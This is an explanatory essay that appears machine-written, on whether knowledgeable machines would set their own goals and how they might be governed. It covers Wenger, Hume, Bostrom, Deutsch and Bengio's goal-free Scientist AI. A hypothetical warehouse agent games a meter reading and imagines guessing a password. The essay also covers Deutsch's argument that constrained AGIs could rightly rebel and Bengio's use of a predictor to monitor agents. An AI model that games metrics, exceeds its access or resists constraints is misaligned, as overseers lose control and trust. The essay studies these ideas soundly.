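# Could machines that possess knowledge set their own goals, and how would they be governed?

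## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, diagnosing an illness or playing a board game. People have usually set the goals, and the machines have worked out how to reach them. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether a machine could also form its own goals. If it could, somebody would have to decide what rules apply and whether they should bind the machine, its makers or its users.

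Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, ties the philosophical question to the practical one in a single sentence of his book *The World After Capital*. Most of the book is about other things. In 2022, as managing partner of the investment firm Union Square Ventures, he argued on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* that human attention has replaced capital as the scarce resource, and that people therefore need more economic, informational and psychological freedom. Machines with wishes of their own come up in an early chapter of the book, *Choices*, as the reason present-day decisions matter unusually much. Wenger writes there that digital technology has enlarged the "space of the possible" (the range of worlds that people could bring about with the tools they have) so much that it now includes "machines that possess knowledge and will eventually want to make choices of their own".

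That sentence leans on claims from other chapters. Wenger never numbers them, but set in order they make an argument of five steps:

1. Computers are universal: given enough memory and time, the kind of machine that already exists can compute anything computable.
2. A machine can therefore compute whatever a human brain computes.
3. Machines can therefore possess knowledge.
4. Machines that possess knowledge "will eventually want to make choices of their own".
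5. The choices that people make now about rules therefore matter more than earlier choices did.

### Universal computers and brains

Wenger bases his claim that computers are universal on the work of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite list of instructions. In *Digital Technology*, another chapter of World After Capital, Wenger writes that Turing had a proof that this simple machine "could compute anything". Turing proved something narrower, and Wenger has merged a theorem, a thesis about human calculation and a claim about physics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland finds versions of the same mistake in Daniel Dennett, John Searle and several other well-known philosophers.

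The theorem applies only to Turing machines. One of them, the universal machine, can compute any function that any other Turing machine can compute. In the same 1936 paper, Turing proved that some numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine. He gave specific examples, but counting is enough to show that such numbers exist. Every possible program can be placed in a numbered list, but there are far too many real numbers to list this way, so most real numbers have no program that would write out their digits.

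The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, links this mathematics to an informal idea, that of an effective method. An effective method is one that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps, by following a finite set of exact instructions without any insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians have little doubt about it, partly because every attempt to make the informal idea exact has produced the same class of functions. Turing thought the arguments for it were ultimately appeals to intuition, though Saul Kripke and others have since argued that it can be proved. The thesis is about people working by rote, and in 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations by hand.

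Wenger's argument needs a different claim, that a Turing machine can reproduce what any physical process, including those in brains, does with information. Copeland calls the general version, that a Turing machine can simulate any process with a mathematical description, the simulation thesis. Nothing Turing or Church proved entails this thesis, and it is false as a claim about every conceivable process. One counterexample is a hypothetical machine that performs its first operation in one second, the next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, the machine would complete infinitely many operations in two seconds, and it could report for any ordinary program whether that program ever stops running. No Turing machine can do this for all programs. Copeland considers it an open empirical question whether actual physics permits anything that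 can compute what a Turing machine cannot.

So the first premise rests on an assumption about physics that could turn out to be wrong. Wenger partly acknowledges this when he says that a discovery about physical reality might one day change our view of what is computable, though he adds that none has done so yet. He also considers whether the brain depends on quantum effects. Such effects would not change what a Turing machine can compute in principle, but simulating them might take it millions of years, so building a machine to match the brain might have to wait for progress in quantum computing. Wenger thinks it unlikely that quantum effects matter for most of what the brain does. Copeland leaves open whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

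The mistake weakens the argument less than one might expect, because a machine need not reproduce a whole brain to possess knowledge. Wenger's better evidence is what machines have done. Go has too many possible plays for a machine to search through them all, yet in 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. These results would stand even if the brain does something that no digital computer can. One could drop the claims about Turing and the brain and start the argument from what machines can already do with information.

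### What a machine would have to possess

In the *Knowledge* chapter of World After Capital, Wenger defines knowledge as information "that humanity has recorded in a medium, and improved over time". This excludes unrecorded information, such as a conversation that nobody wrote down or the DNA in a cell, though a recorded genome sequence can qualify. It also excludes data that computers store but nobody analyses, because that data is never improved. Art, music and literature count as knowledge, as does science. People improve knowledge through what Wenger calls the critical process, in which they criticise existing knowledge and propose alternatives. His example, in the later chapter *Power of Knowledge*, is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. If nobody had improved on that theory, he suggests, chemists might not have found oxygen and nitrogen, and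 farmers might have had no synthetic fertiliser.

This definition describes something stored in libraries, and it doesn't make clear what it would mean for a machine to possess it. A disk containing an encyclopedia holds recorded and improved information, but nobody expects the disk to want anything. Possession probably also requires taking part in what Wenger calls the knowledge loop, in which someone learns something, uses it to create something new, and shares the result for others to learn from. He writes that digital technology lets machines take part in this loop themselves. So from here on, possessing knowledge means holding information in a form that the possessor can use, criticise and improve, whether or not the possessor feels anything.

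On that reading, the third step is plausible. In a later post on his blog Continuations, Wenger credits access to knowledge with the surprising success of large language models. These are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. Any dispute over how well a given model criticises what it has absorbed is about degree.

### The step from knowing to wanting

The fourth step of the argument moves from what machines know to what they want, and Wenger does not explain the move. He opens the chapter that contains the sentence by arguing that technology does not want anything and only makes a better world possible. This is a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose book is called What Technology Wants. Wenger says that economics does not want anything either, and he argues against Karl Marx and Francis Fukuyama that history does not. He says that choices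 belong to people, but at the end of the fourth paragraph he writes that machines will want to make some. These claims are consistent, because a particular machine may have a goal even if technology as a whole has none. But Wenger does not say what a machine needs, beyond knowledge, before it wants something.

He also treats what such machines could do as what they will do. The word "potential" in the sentence from *Choices* hedges whether they will ever exist, but the sentence does not hedge what they would do if they existed. Universality, even if granted in full, shows only that if wanting is one of the things brains compute, a computer could compute it too. It does not follow that every computer with enough knowledge will do so, just as not every computer plays Go.

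Wenger's own definitions widen the gap. Animals, he writes in the later post, cannot learn from knowledge because they have none in his sense of the word. Yet a dog wants its dinner. Something other than recorded and improved information must produce the wanting in the dog, and Wenger does not say whether a machine would need that something too. (Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge could ever bring desire along with it, a dispute he does not enter.)

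Wenger comes closest to connecting knowledge with goals in Philosophy Mondays, a series on his blog, Continuations. He writes that people choose their actions by exercising judgment "informed by values which are based on knowledge". In another post he adds that if values are based on knowledge, one has to consider what follows for intelligent machines, which also have access to knowledge. The series is about how anyone *should* choose, and Wenger hopes that artificial intelligences will find it useful too. One could use it to argue that knowledge supplies values and values supply choices, but advice on choosing well is useful to a being that already chooses, and doesn't explain why a being that merely knows things would start choosing.

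"Want" can't have its everyday meaning here either. Wenger thinks digital machines may never be capable of one function of the brain, having qualia, which is the philosophers' word for felt experience, such as what it is like to be cold. We assume that a thermostat displays the temperature but feels nothing. He assumes the same of a self-driving car on a winding road, where a human driver might feel a thrill. If wanting were a feeling, a machine without feelings could never want anything, and the fourth step would conflict with the chapter the first two come from. So "want" has to mean that a system steers towards some outcome and corrects its course when something gets in the way, as a Go program does when it plays to win.

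Wenger has wavered on how much inner life a machine would need to count as human. In an earlier Continuations post, *Preparing for Superintelligence*, he argued that a general artificial intelligence would not need emotions, since people vary widely in how they handle them, and he cited psychopathy as an example. In the book, he instead asked whether emotions and consciousness were necessary, without settling on an answer.

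Wenger's conclusion about present-day choices survives without the fourth step, though in a weaker form. A wider range of possible outcomes makes choices matter more if choices affect outcomes, as Wenger holds they do. He ranks the change with the coming of agriculture and industry, because a universal machine can in principle do any computation and one more copy of a digital good costs nothing. A machine with a great deal of knowledge but no goals of its own would still give a lot of power to whoever directed it, but the rules in that case would apply to the people directing it. Rules about a machine's own goals make sense only if machines can have such goals, and to show that they can, the argument needs its fourth step or a better replacement.

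### What Wenger proposes

The chapter *Choices* contains no rules for machines. Wenger discusses the car, which needed public roads, agreement on which side to drive on, and a change in social norms before women could drive it. His example of bad regulation is the early British law that required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a red flag. The rest of the chapter concerns self-discipline. Wenger argues that people should train themselves, with help from Stoic or Buddhist practice, to keep thinking critically despite the volume of online information. The regulation he promises for later in the book is meant to give people more economic freedom and better access to information.

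In the conclusion of *World After Capital*, Wenger calls machines with artificial general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people do) "neohumans". He argues that they should clearly have human rights if they are human, and his test for being human is the ability to create and use knowledge. He worries that people might accidentally create a large class of new humans, fail to recognise them and mistreat them. However, a machine could pass his test without wanting or feeling anything, and it is hard to see what would count as mistreating such a machine. Wenger does not discuss this problem.

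Wenger is also concerned about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any person, and discusses policy in *Thinking About AI*, a 2023 post on Continuations. He summarises the fear that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals, find people in the way and remove them. He expects a good chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but holds that any likelihood of the feared outcome above zero calls for caution. He nevertheless rejects the two remedies then under discussion, a six-month moratorium on AI research and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to shut it down entirely. He argues that humanity has failed to coordinate globally even on more obvious threats, and that nobody should want governments to control shipments of the specialised chips on which AI runs.

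Wenger instead calls for a well-funded effort to build a benign superintelligence, on a scale that governments can most easily afford. Developers currently train a model on text from the web and then try to restrain it with human feedback, in which people judge its answers and further training favours the ones they prefer. He compares this to raising a child without moral guidance and telling it off now and then. He wants a large body of moral reasoning to form the core of the system before it is trained on the rest of the world's output, though he concedes that deciding what goes into that body is a key challenge. He also wants societies to become more resilient to disasters of every kind, for example by making chips in many more places.

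In the Continuations post *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, published later the same year, he proposes rules for the companies that build AI. They should disclose each model's training data and training cost, and any service that runs on AI should name the models it uses. They should also be required to give outside programmers access, as a check on market power. For very large models that anyone can download, he prefers a temporary voluntary moratorium to a government ban. His long-term answer is a world with much less privacy, in which neighbours, and superintelligences loyal to humanity, would notice someone building a weapon in a basement.

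In 2023 he treated the lack of global coordination as a reason to look for alternatives to a slowdown. His view has since shifted a little. In the later post, written after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that humanity needs universal values to give superintelligent machines something to conform to or, if that turns out to be impossible, to sustain a global, enforced slowdown.

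The plan for a benign superintelligence supposes that the right reading list, given early, can make a machine good. If so, the machine's goals come largely from the people who chose the list, and it is unclear in what sense they would be the machine's own.

### Goals, agents and one warehouse

In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards even when circumstances change. A steady temperature is a thermostat's goal because, if someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer. Running up the gas bill is not its goal, although it does that too, because if the price of gas fell by half, the thermostat would do nothing to raise the bill again. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is one that it adopts only because it helps with another goal.

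An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to pursue a goal. In a University of Oxford interview (2022) about his lectures on artificial agents, the philosopher Peter Railton similarly described an agent as something that acts on its environment, receives information and rewards from it, and adapts its behaviour in response. A simple thermostat doesn't meet that definition because it never changes how it works. Railton was particularly interested in agents that make some of their own decisions.

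Suppose a company gives such an agent the task of cutting a warehouse's energy bill. The agent works out that heating accounts for much of the cost and asks the building manager for access to the heating schedule. Nobody told it to seek access, so in a modest sense this goal is its own. But the goal is a subgoal, and lasts only as long as it is useful for the task. If the same agent were moved to a cold store with no heating, it would stop asking for access to the schedule.

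Now suppose that the developers trained the agent in simulated warehouses and scored it by the reading on the electricity meter. In the simulations, a low reading always went with low energy use. The real building has an unmetered socket in the yard, and the agent has the forklift trucks charge there. The reading and the bill both drop, but the warehouse uses as much power as before. This could still be a way of doing what the company asked. To find out, the electricity supplier could install a new meter that covers the yard and leave the old one in place. An agent that wanted a low bill would start saving power in the yard. If this agent keeps holding down the old reading, which no longer affects what anyone pays, then it has an unintended learned goal, one that training produced but the developers did not mean to give it.

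In the last case, the agent weighs up what is worth doing, stops trying to lower the bill, and decides to study the weather instead. It keeps studying the weather even as the bill climbs. If it were doing so to predict demand for heating, this would be another subgoal, and it would stop when the forecasts no longer saved money. A goal that a system adopts for its own sake through its own deliberation is a self-set final goal, the strongest sense of "its own goal". Behaviour alone would not establish that a goal is self-set, because an agent whose training had accidentally left it with a fixation on weather might act in exactly the same way. To tell the two apart, one would have to know how the goal came about.

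Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. An agent can be misaligned even when it pursues the goal the company set. Asking the manager for the heating schedule is fine, but guessing the manager's password to get it would be misaligned conduct, though the goal is the same. The agent that holds down the meter reading has the wrong goal. From the company's point of view, the agent that studies the weather does too, though it may do no harm beyond neglecting its work.

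Wenger's phrase "choices of their own" most naturally describes the agent that takes up the weather. His remedy is to train machines on moral reasoning first and the web afterwards. This fits the agent with the meter better, because it changes what training puts into a machine. It would also help with goals a machine sets for itself, but only if the machine's deliberation starts from what it got in training.

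## Does a machine that knows things have to want things?

Wenger's argument depends on a link between knowing things and wanting things. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that knowledge alone could never make someone want something. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a machine able to create knowledge as people do would also have to choose its own motives. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues treat wants as something engineers can choose to leave out, and have sketched a machine that would know a great deal without wanting anything.

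### Hume's merchant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume distinguished reasoning about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, from reasoning about what causes what. He argued that neither is enough to make anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to settle what he owes. If he didn't care about the debt, knowing the total would not lead him to pay it. Likewise, knowing that a medicine cures fevers leads people to take it only if they want to get rid of a fever. A belief therefore leads to action only when combined with a desire, which Hume called a passion, and reason's role is to work out how to satisfy that desire.

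Hume also argued that no fact can contradict a passion. A belief represents the world and may be false, but he thought that anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, represents nothing. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if a list differs from what is in the basket, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket.

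Critics object that people often act without feeling any desire, as when someone fills in a tax return and feels only boredom. Hume replied that some passions are so calm that we notice them only by what they make us do, and mistake them for reason. This answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test on people, since one can always suppose that a calm passion caused whatever they did.

Simple machines make a clearer test, because we know what their makers put in. A thermometer and a thermostat can hold the same information about a room, but the thermostat also has a temperature setting and a switch. Without those, it is just a thermometer, and no improvement in its accuracy will make it turn on the heating.

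Decision theory, the mathematics of choice, draws the line in the same place. In its standard model, an agent picks the action *a* that has the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose the warehouse agent learns that switching the heating off overnight has a 90% chance of lowering the bill and a 20% chance of bursting a pipe. If the agent values a saving at +1 and a burst pipe at −2, switching off scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Leaving the heating on scores 0, so the agent switches it off. If the agent values a burst pipe at −10, switching off scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and the heating stays on. If it values both outcomes at 0, both options score 0 and the agent has no reason to choose either. Better knowledge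 of plumbing would make the 90% and 20% estimates more accurate, but it would not determine the value the agent assigns to a burst pipe.

The formula shows that one can build a machine on Hume's plan, with all its knowledge in one part and all its wants in another. It doesn't prove Hume right, because whoever writes it has already made value a separate term.

### Possible minds and likely ones

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, made a related claim about machines in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. (Orthogonal axes on a graph are at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding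 means to ends. He thinks a machine could far exceed every human in that skill and still have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach.

The word "almost" covers some real exceptions. A machine too simple to have the concept of democracy cannot aim at democracy, and one whose final goal was to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence if it succeeded. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, suggests that Bostrom may have hedged to allow for a machine whose final goal is to destroy itself.

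Bostrom's thesis concerns only which minds could exist, though people often take it for a forecast. Developers train systems on human writing and reward conduct that customers like, which probably makes some goals far more common than others. Bostrom also lists ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, such as looking at what its designers were trying to build. The thesis does imply that we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that a goal like counting sand is pointless.

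Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it do so. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the hypothesis, and no such disaster followed. This is weak evidence about how systems of that kind are likely to behave, but it isn't evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because one well-behaved machine doesn't show that a badly behaved one is impossible.

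The thesis leaves open whether a machine that knows things must want things, because it pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal and so assumes there is a goal. Bruiger, like Bostrom, raises the prior question of whether a general intelligence could exist without being an agent. Bruiger thinks it could. He holds that goal-seeking comes from desire and feeling, which come from having a stake in one's own survival. The only true agents we know are organisms, which build and maintain themselves. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, has no such stake. Bruiger writes that if it took over the internet to improve its chess, it would be because a person had made the insane decision to tell it to.

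Bruiger goes too far when he says that a true agent's only final goal is its own existence. Worker bees die defending the hive, and parents run into burning houses to save their children. He is more persuasive about Deep Blue. He argues that a machine that cannot win if someone switches it off will not necessarily guard the switch, since it would also need an instruction to let nothing stand in its way. That is not quite right, because any planner looks for ways around the obstacles it can represent. A route finder, for example, avoids a closed road without being told to overcome obstacles. But Deep Blue could represent only chess positions, so it could not plan around being switched off. A machine's knowledge limits which obstacles its goals can lead it to tackle, and a machine with wide knowledge and no goals would have no reason to tackle any.

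### Reasons that are supposed to move us

Rationalists in ethics reject Hume's picture. They hold, as Immanuel Kant did, that recognizing a reason to act can itself move someone to act. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that this is how we look after our own futures. If I learn that I'll be in pain next week unless I see a dentist, I have a reason to book an appointment now. I may well come to want one, but I want it because I have seen the reason. Humeans reply that I must already have cared about my future. Both sides can agree that a desire is present whenever someone acts, but they disagree about whether the desire or the recognition of the reason comes first.

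If the rationalists are right, a machine that understood enough might start to want things, perhaps good things. But they usually add a condition. Christine Korsgaard, in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), held that reasons move us insofar as we are rational. A depressed person can see every reason to get up and still stay in bed. Similarly, a machine that understood every argument for kindness and did nothing would not refute the view, because the rationalist would say it wasn't fully rational. So we can't use the theory to predict what a particular machine will want until we can tell whether it is fully rational in this sense.

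Bostrom framed his thesis to avoid this problem. It relates goals to intelligence, not to rationality, so it would hold even if some moral truths motivated every fully rational being. A machine might be very good at prediction and planning but lack whatever makes reasons motivating.

A language model can write a good case for keeping promises and then a good case for breaking them. It has knowledge in Wenger's sense, since it can use, criticise and improve these arguments. A rationalist will say that the model must also grasp them as reasons for it to act. That may be true, but the capacity to be moved by those reasons is then a further requirement, which knowledge in Wenger's sense does not supply.

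### Deutsch on disobedience

Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, starts from creativity instead of ethics. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that thinking means creating explanations, and that there is only one way to do that. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess, criticise their guesses and guess again. Even someone copying a person who is lighting a fire has to guess what the grooved stick and the kindling are for. No rule can identify the true explanation in advance. The search has no fixed target either, because in Deutsch's view objectives are themselves ideas, which people invent as they think and improve as they would any other idea.

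Deutsch therefore thinks that nobody can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by fixing its objective. He contrasts AGI with chess programs, which programmers have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by increasingly narrowing their search to lines of play that lead towards a win. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also decline to play, abandon a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. Chess programs play well because they cannot consider such alternatives. Deutsch uses an old teaching acronym, TOM, the "Totally Obedient Moron", for every program written so far, and says that an AGI would be the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

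Deutsch thinks an AGI would therefore be a person, and that making one would be more like raising a child than writing software. He considers building one that could not help playing chess as immoral as raising a child unable to choose a path in life. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk by Deutsch, calls shackling an AGI's thinking slavery. Deutsch says AGIs enslaved this way would have the right to rebel, and that some eventually would. He proposes to prevent an uprising by giving AGIs full human rights and membership in an open society, where most people behave decently for reasons other than fear of punishment.

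The argument goes from "objectives can be revised" to "no objective can be fixed", but the second doesn't follow from the first. A novelist hired to write a murder mystery can be very inventive and still have to include a murder. Deutsch's own account of prehistory also counts against his argument. He believes that early humans were creative enough to learn language and toolmaking by guesswork, yet their cultures trained them into almost perfect conformity for hundreds of thousands of years. In an interview transcript, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he allows that it may have been one or two million. If so, humans were both creative and obedient for most of their existence.

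Deutsch would answer that conformity impaired people's creativity so badly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. This claim is weaker than saying a creative being cannot obey, and we can check it against machines. If obedience cripples the creation of knowledge, systems that work on whatever problem someone sets them should produce little that is new.

### The mathematics of 2026

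In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a staff member, Jarred Sumner, had set its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that the zeros of a certain function that bear on the primes all lie on a single line. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had previously proved.

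Popper could have used this as an illustration, since it involved hundreds of guesses, most of them wrong, and a great deal of criticism to weed them out. Yet Sumner supplied the motive. Claude chose what to try, so it chose subgoals, as the warehouse agent did when it asked for the heating schedule. Anthropic calls the new bound an "unintended byproduct" of the request, but that doesn't make it a final goal of Claude's, since anyone who failed to solve the whole problem would hope to salvage a partial result.

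OpenAI published something similar the same month. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten problems, none of which had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model generated the arguments, and people helped turn them into manuscripts. The computation used to generate the arguments would have cost a customer roughly $2,000.

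Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked in a simplified setting and steered their work to the right place to try it, and that Claude "far outpaced" him after that.

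In all these cases people had picked the question, often long before the machine existed. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that the problem an AI model resolved in July had been open since 1939. People also choose the questions used to test whether AI can do original mathematics. Working mathematicians proposed the unsolved problems described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. For a later test, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose his favourites among Paul Erdős's open problems, and he chose 68.

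Deutsch could say that none of this is knowledge in his sense, because it doesn't explain anything, and he could cite some mathematicians in support. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the Fields medallist Terence Tao as saying of Alpöge and Claude's proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". Maksym Radziwiłł complained, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that another Fields medallist, James Maynard, thinks no human yet fully understands the proof.

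This defence works less well for the August result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians could restate that argument in a short note for experts, and two outside specialists looked over the paper. Claude had noticed that some recent work on the zeros fitted together with a paper from 2000 in a way nobody had used. People can follow that and see why the bound holds. The big proof may also become easier to understand with time. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have already cut it to about 76,000 lines and that readable accounts are starting to appear.

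Deutsch's comparison with chess is a stronger argument. A proof in Lean either passes the checker or fails, so mathematics has something very like checkmate. Most fields have no such test. No program can certify a theory of why the Roman Empire fell, for example. Even in mathematics, the checker settles only whether a proof establishes a formal statement. When Anthropic released another Claude-written proof in November, on a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations, it acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the intended mathematical claims. So the results don't show how well an obedient machine would do in fields without such a test.

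The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports an exchange, from before these results, between Deutsch and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Deutsch said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of fitting gravity together with quantum theory, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

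In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University and OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat describes the preprint as unverified and contested. Even if the theory holds up, it would meet at most part of Altman's test, which also requires the machine to have picked the problem. VentureBeat concludes that human researchers still set the agenda across the whole wave of results.

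It is not obvious how anyone would mark the second half of the test, because a language model can produce a fluent account of why it chose a problem whether or not it chose it. Deutsch seems to know this. In an interview covered by Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he said the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in the machine. He called present systems "obedient optimizers". Perhaps he would accept a machine's story about its motives only if such a theory supported it, in which case nobody can run Altman's test yet.

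The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks people are changing the standard that AI has to meet. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts a colleague's argument that AI cannot be creative because no AI has ever posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that a question gains that standing over years, as mathematicians come to care about it, whereas the best models have been doing independent research-level work for less than a year. He is right that the lack of a famous machine-made question proves little. But his reply concerns what machines can ask, and a machine might be brilliant at inventing questions on request and still have no preference about which to pursue. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, says it is people who have to decide what they want to know and what to do with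 the knowledge.

The results do count against the idea that obedience ruins the creation of knowledge, at least where a machine can check the answers. The motives in every case were Sumner's or Alpöge's, and Claude still found things that nobody knew. Deutsch can still insist that *general* intelligence includes choosing one's motives, so a machine that doesn't choose them is not an AGI, however much it discovers. But that argument is close to a definition, and it doesn't help Wenger, whose machines only have to possess knowledge.

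### A scientist with nothing to gain

The idea of a very knowledgeable machine without goals is older than Bengio's proposal. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the prospects for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The same year Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI as a tool, like a map service that finds the best route and leaves the driving to you. Bruiger also prefers tools, following the engineer Eric Drexler.

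Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues gave the idea a more detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that training AI systems to imitate people or to please them, as developers do today, can give the systems aims of their own. Their two-part alternative, Scientist AI, would try only to explain what it observes.

The first is a world model, which proposes theories to account for the data. It doesn't settle on a favourite. It gives each theory a probability by Bayes' rule:

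P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its plausibility beforehand multiplied by how strongly it predicted the data. Simpler theories start out more plausible. A sentence on a website counts as a fact about what somebody wrote, and the theory has to explain why they wrote it. Possible explanations include that the sentence is true or that the writer was selling something.

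The second part is an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose the warehouse's electricity reading has gone up, and the world model assigns a probability of 3/4 to a worn door seal on the cold store and 1/4 to a faulty meter. The manager asks whether a new seal would bring the reading down. The chance is 90% if the seal is to blame and 10% if the meter is, so the answer is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7. A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 90%. Scientist AI answers 70%, but it doesn't order a seal and has no preference about whether the manager does.

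Bengio and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and the means to affect the world, and they try to keep the first while reducing the other two. Their machine outputs only a probability, and it has no lasting goals or built-in awareness of its own situation. Training pushes it towards the correct probability. Because each question has only one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, the machine has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. They expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct probability, so the system should become safer as it becomes more capable.

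One weakness is that some predictions change what they predict. If everyone trusts the machine and it predicts that a bank will collapse, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If it had predicted that the bank would survive, the bank would have survived. Either prediction would have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine makes, and whatever does determine it affects the world. Armstrong suggested scoring oracles only on answers that nobody reads, so that they learn to predict a world their answers don't affect. But such answers may be misleading once people do read them.

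A good predictor is also very easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to ask it which action is most likely to lower the bill, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The predictor still has no goal, but the predictor and the loop together behave as though they had one, and they would be very capable if the predictor were clever enough. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could misuse the machine like this, and they don't claim that a technical design removes the need for rules on what people build. They also propose using the predictor as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to serious harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. The design rightly leaves people to judge what counts as harm and what probability is too high, but this means the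 guardrail depends on how well they make those value judgments.

The commercial objection may be the hardest to meet. Buyers want the bill paid and the seal replaced, and a system that only gives probabilities does neither. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would also beat tools because they would learn better, since they can choose their own experiments, look things up and decide how to use their computing time instead of waiting for questions. The mathematical work of August 2026 fits his argument well. Claude's subagents ran 2,400 commands on a computer and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. A system that only answered questions would have needed someone to do all that for it, and Sumner could not have said which mathematical checks to run.

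In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach. His group expects companies to keep building agents, so the guardrail is an important part of the proposal. If it works, a company could keep its agents and add a machine without goals to monitor them. Scientist AI could also suggest experiments for researchers to run, which would recover some of what it loses by not acting. How much depends on the field, because waiting for a person would barely slow a three-year drug trial but would greatly slow a search that tries hundreds of ideas in a few days.

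### What has to be added

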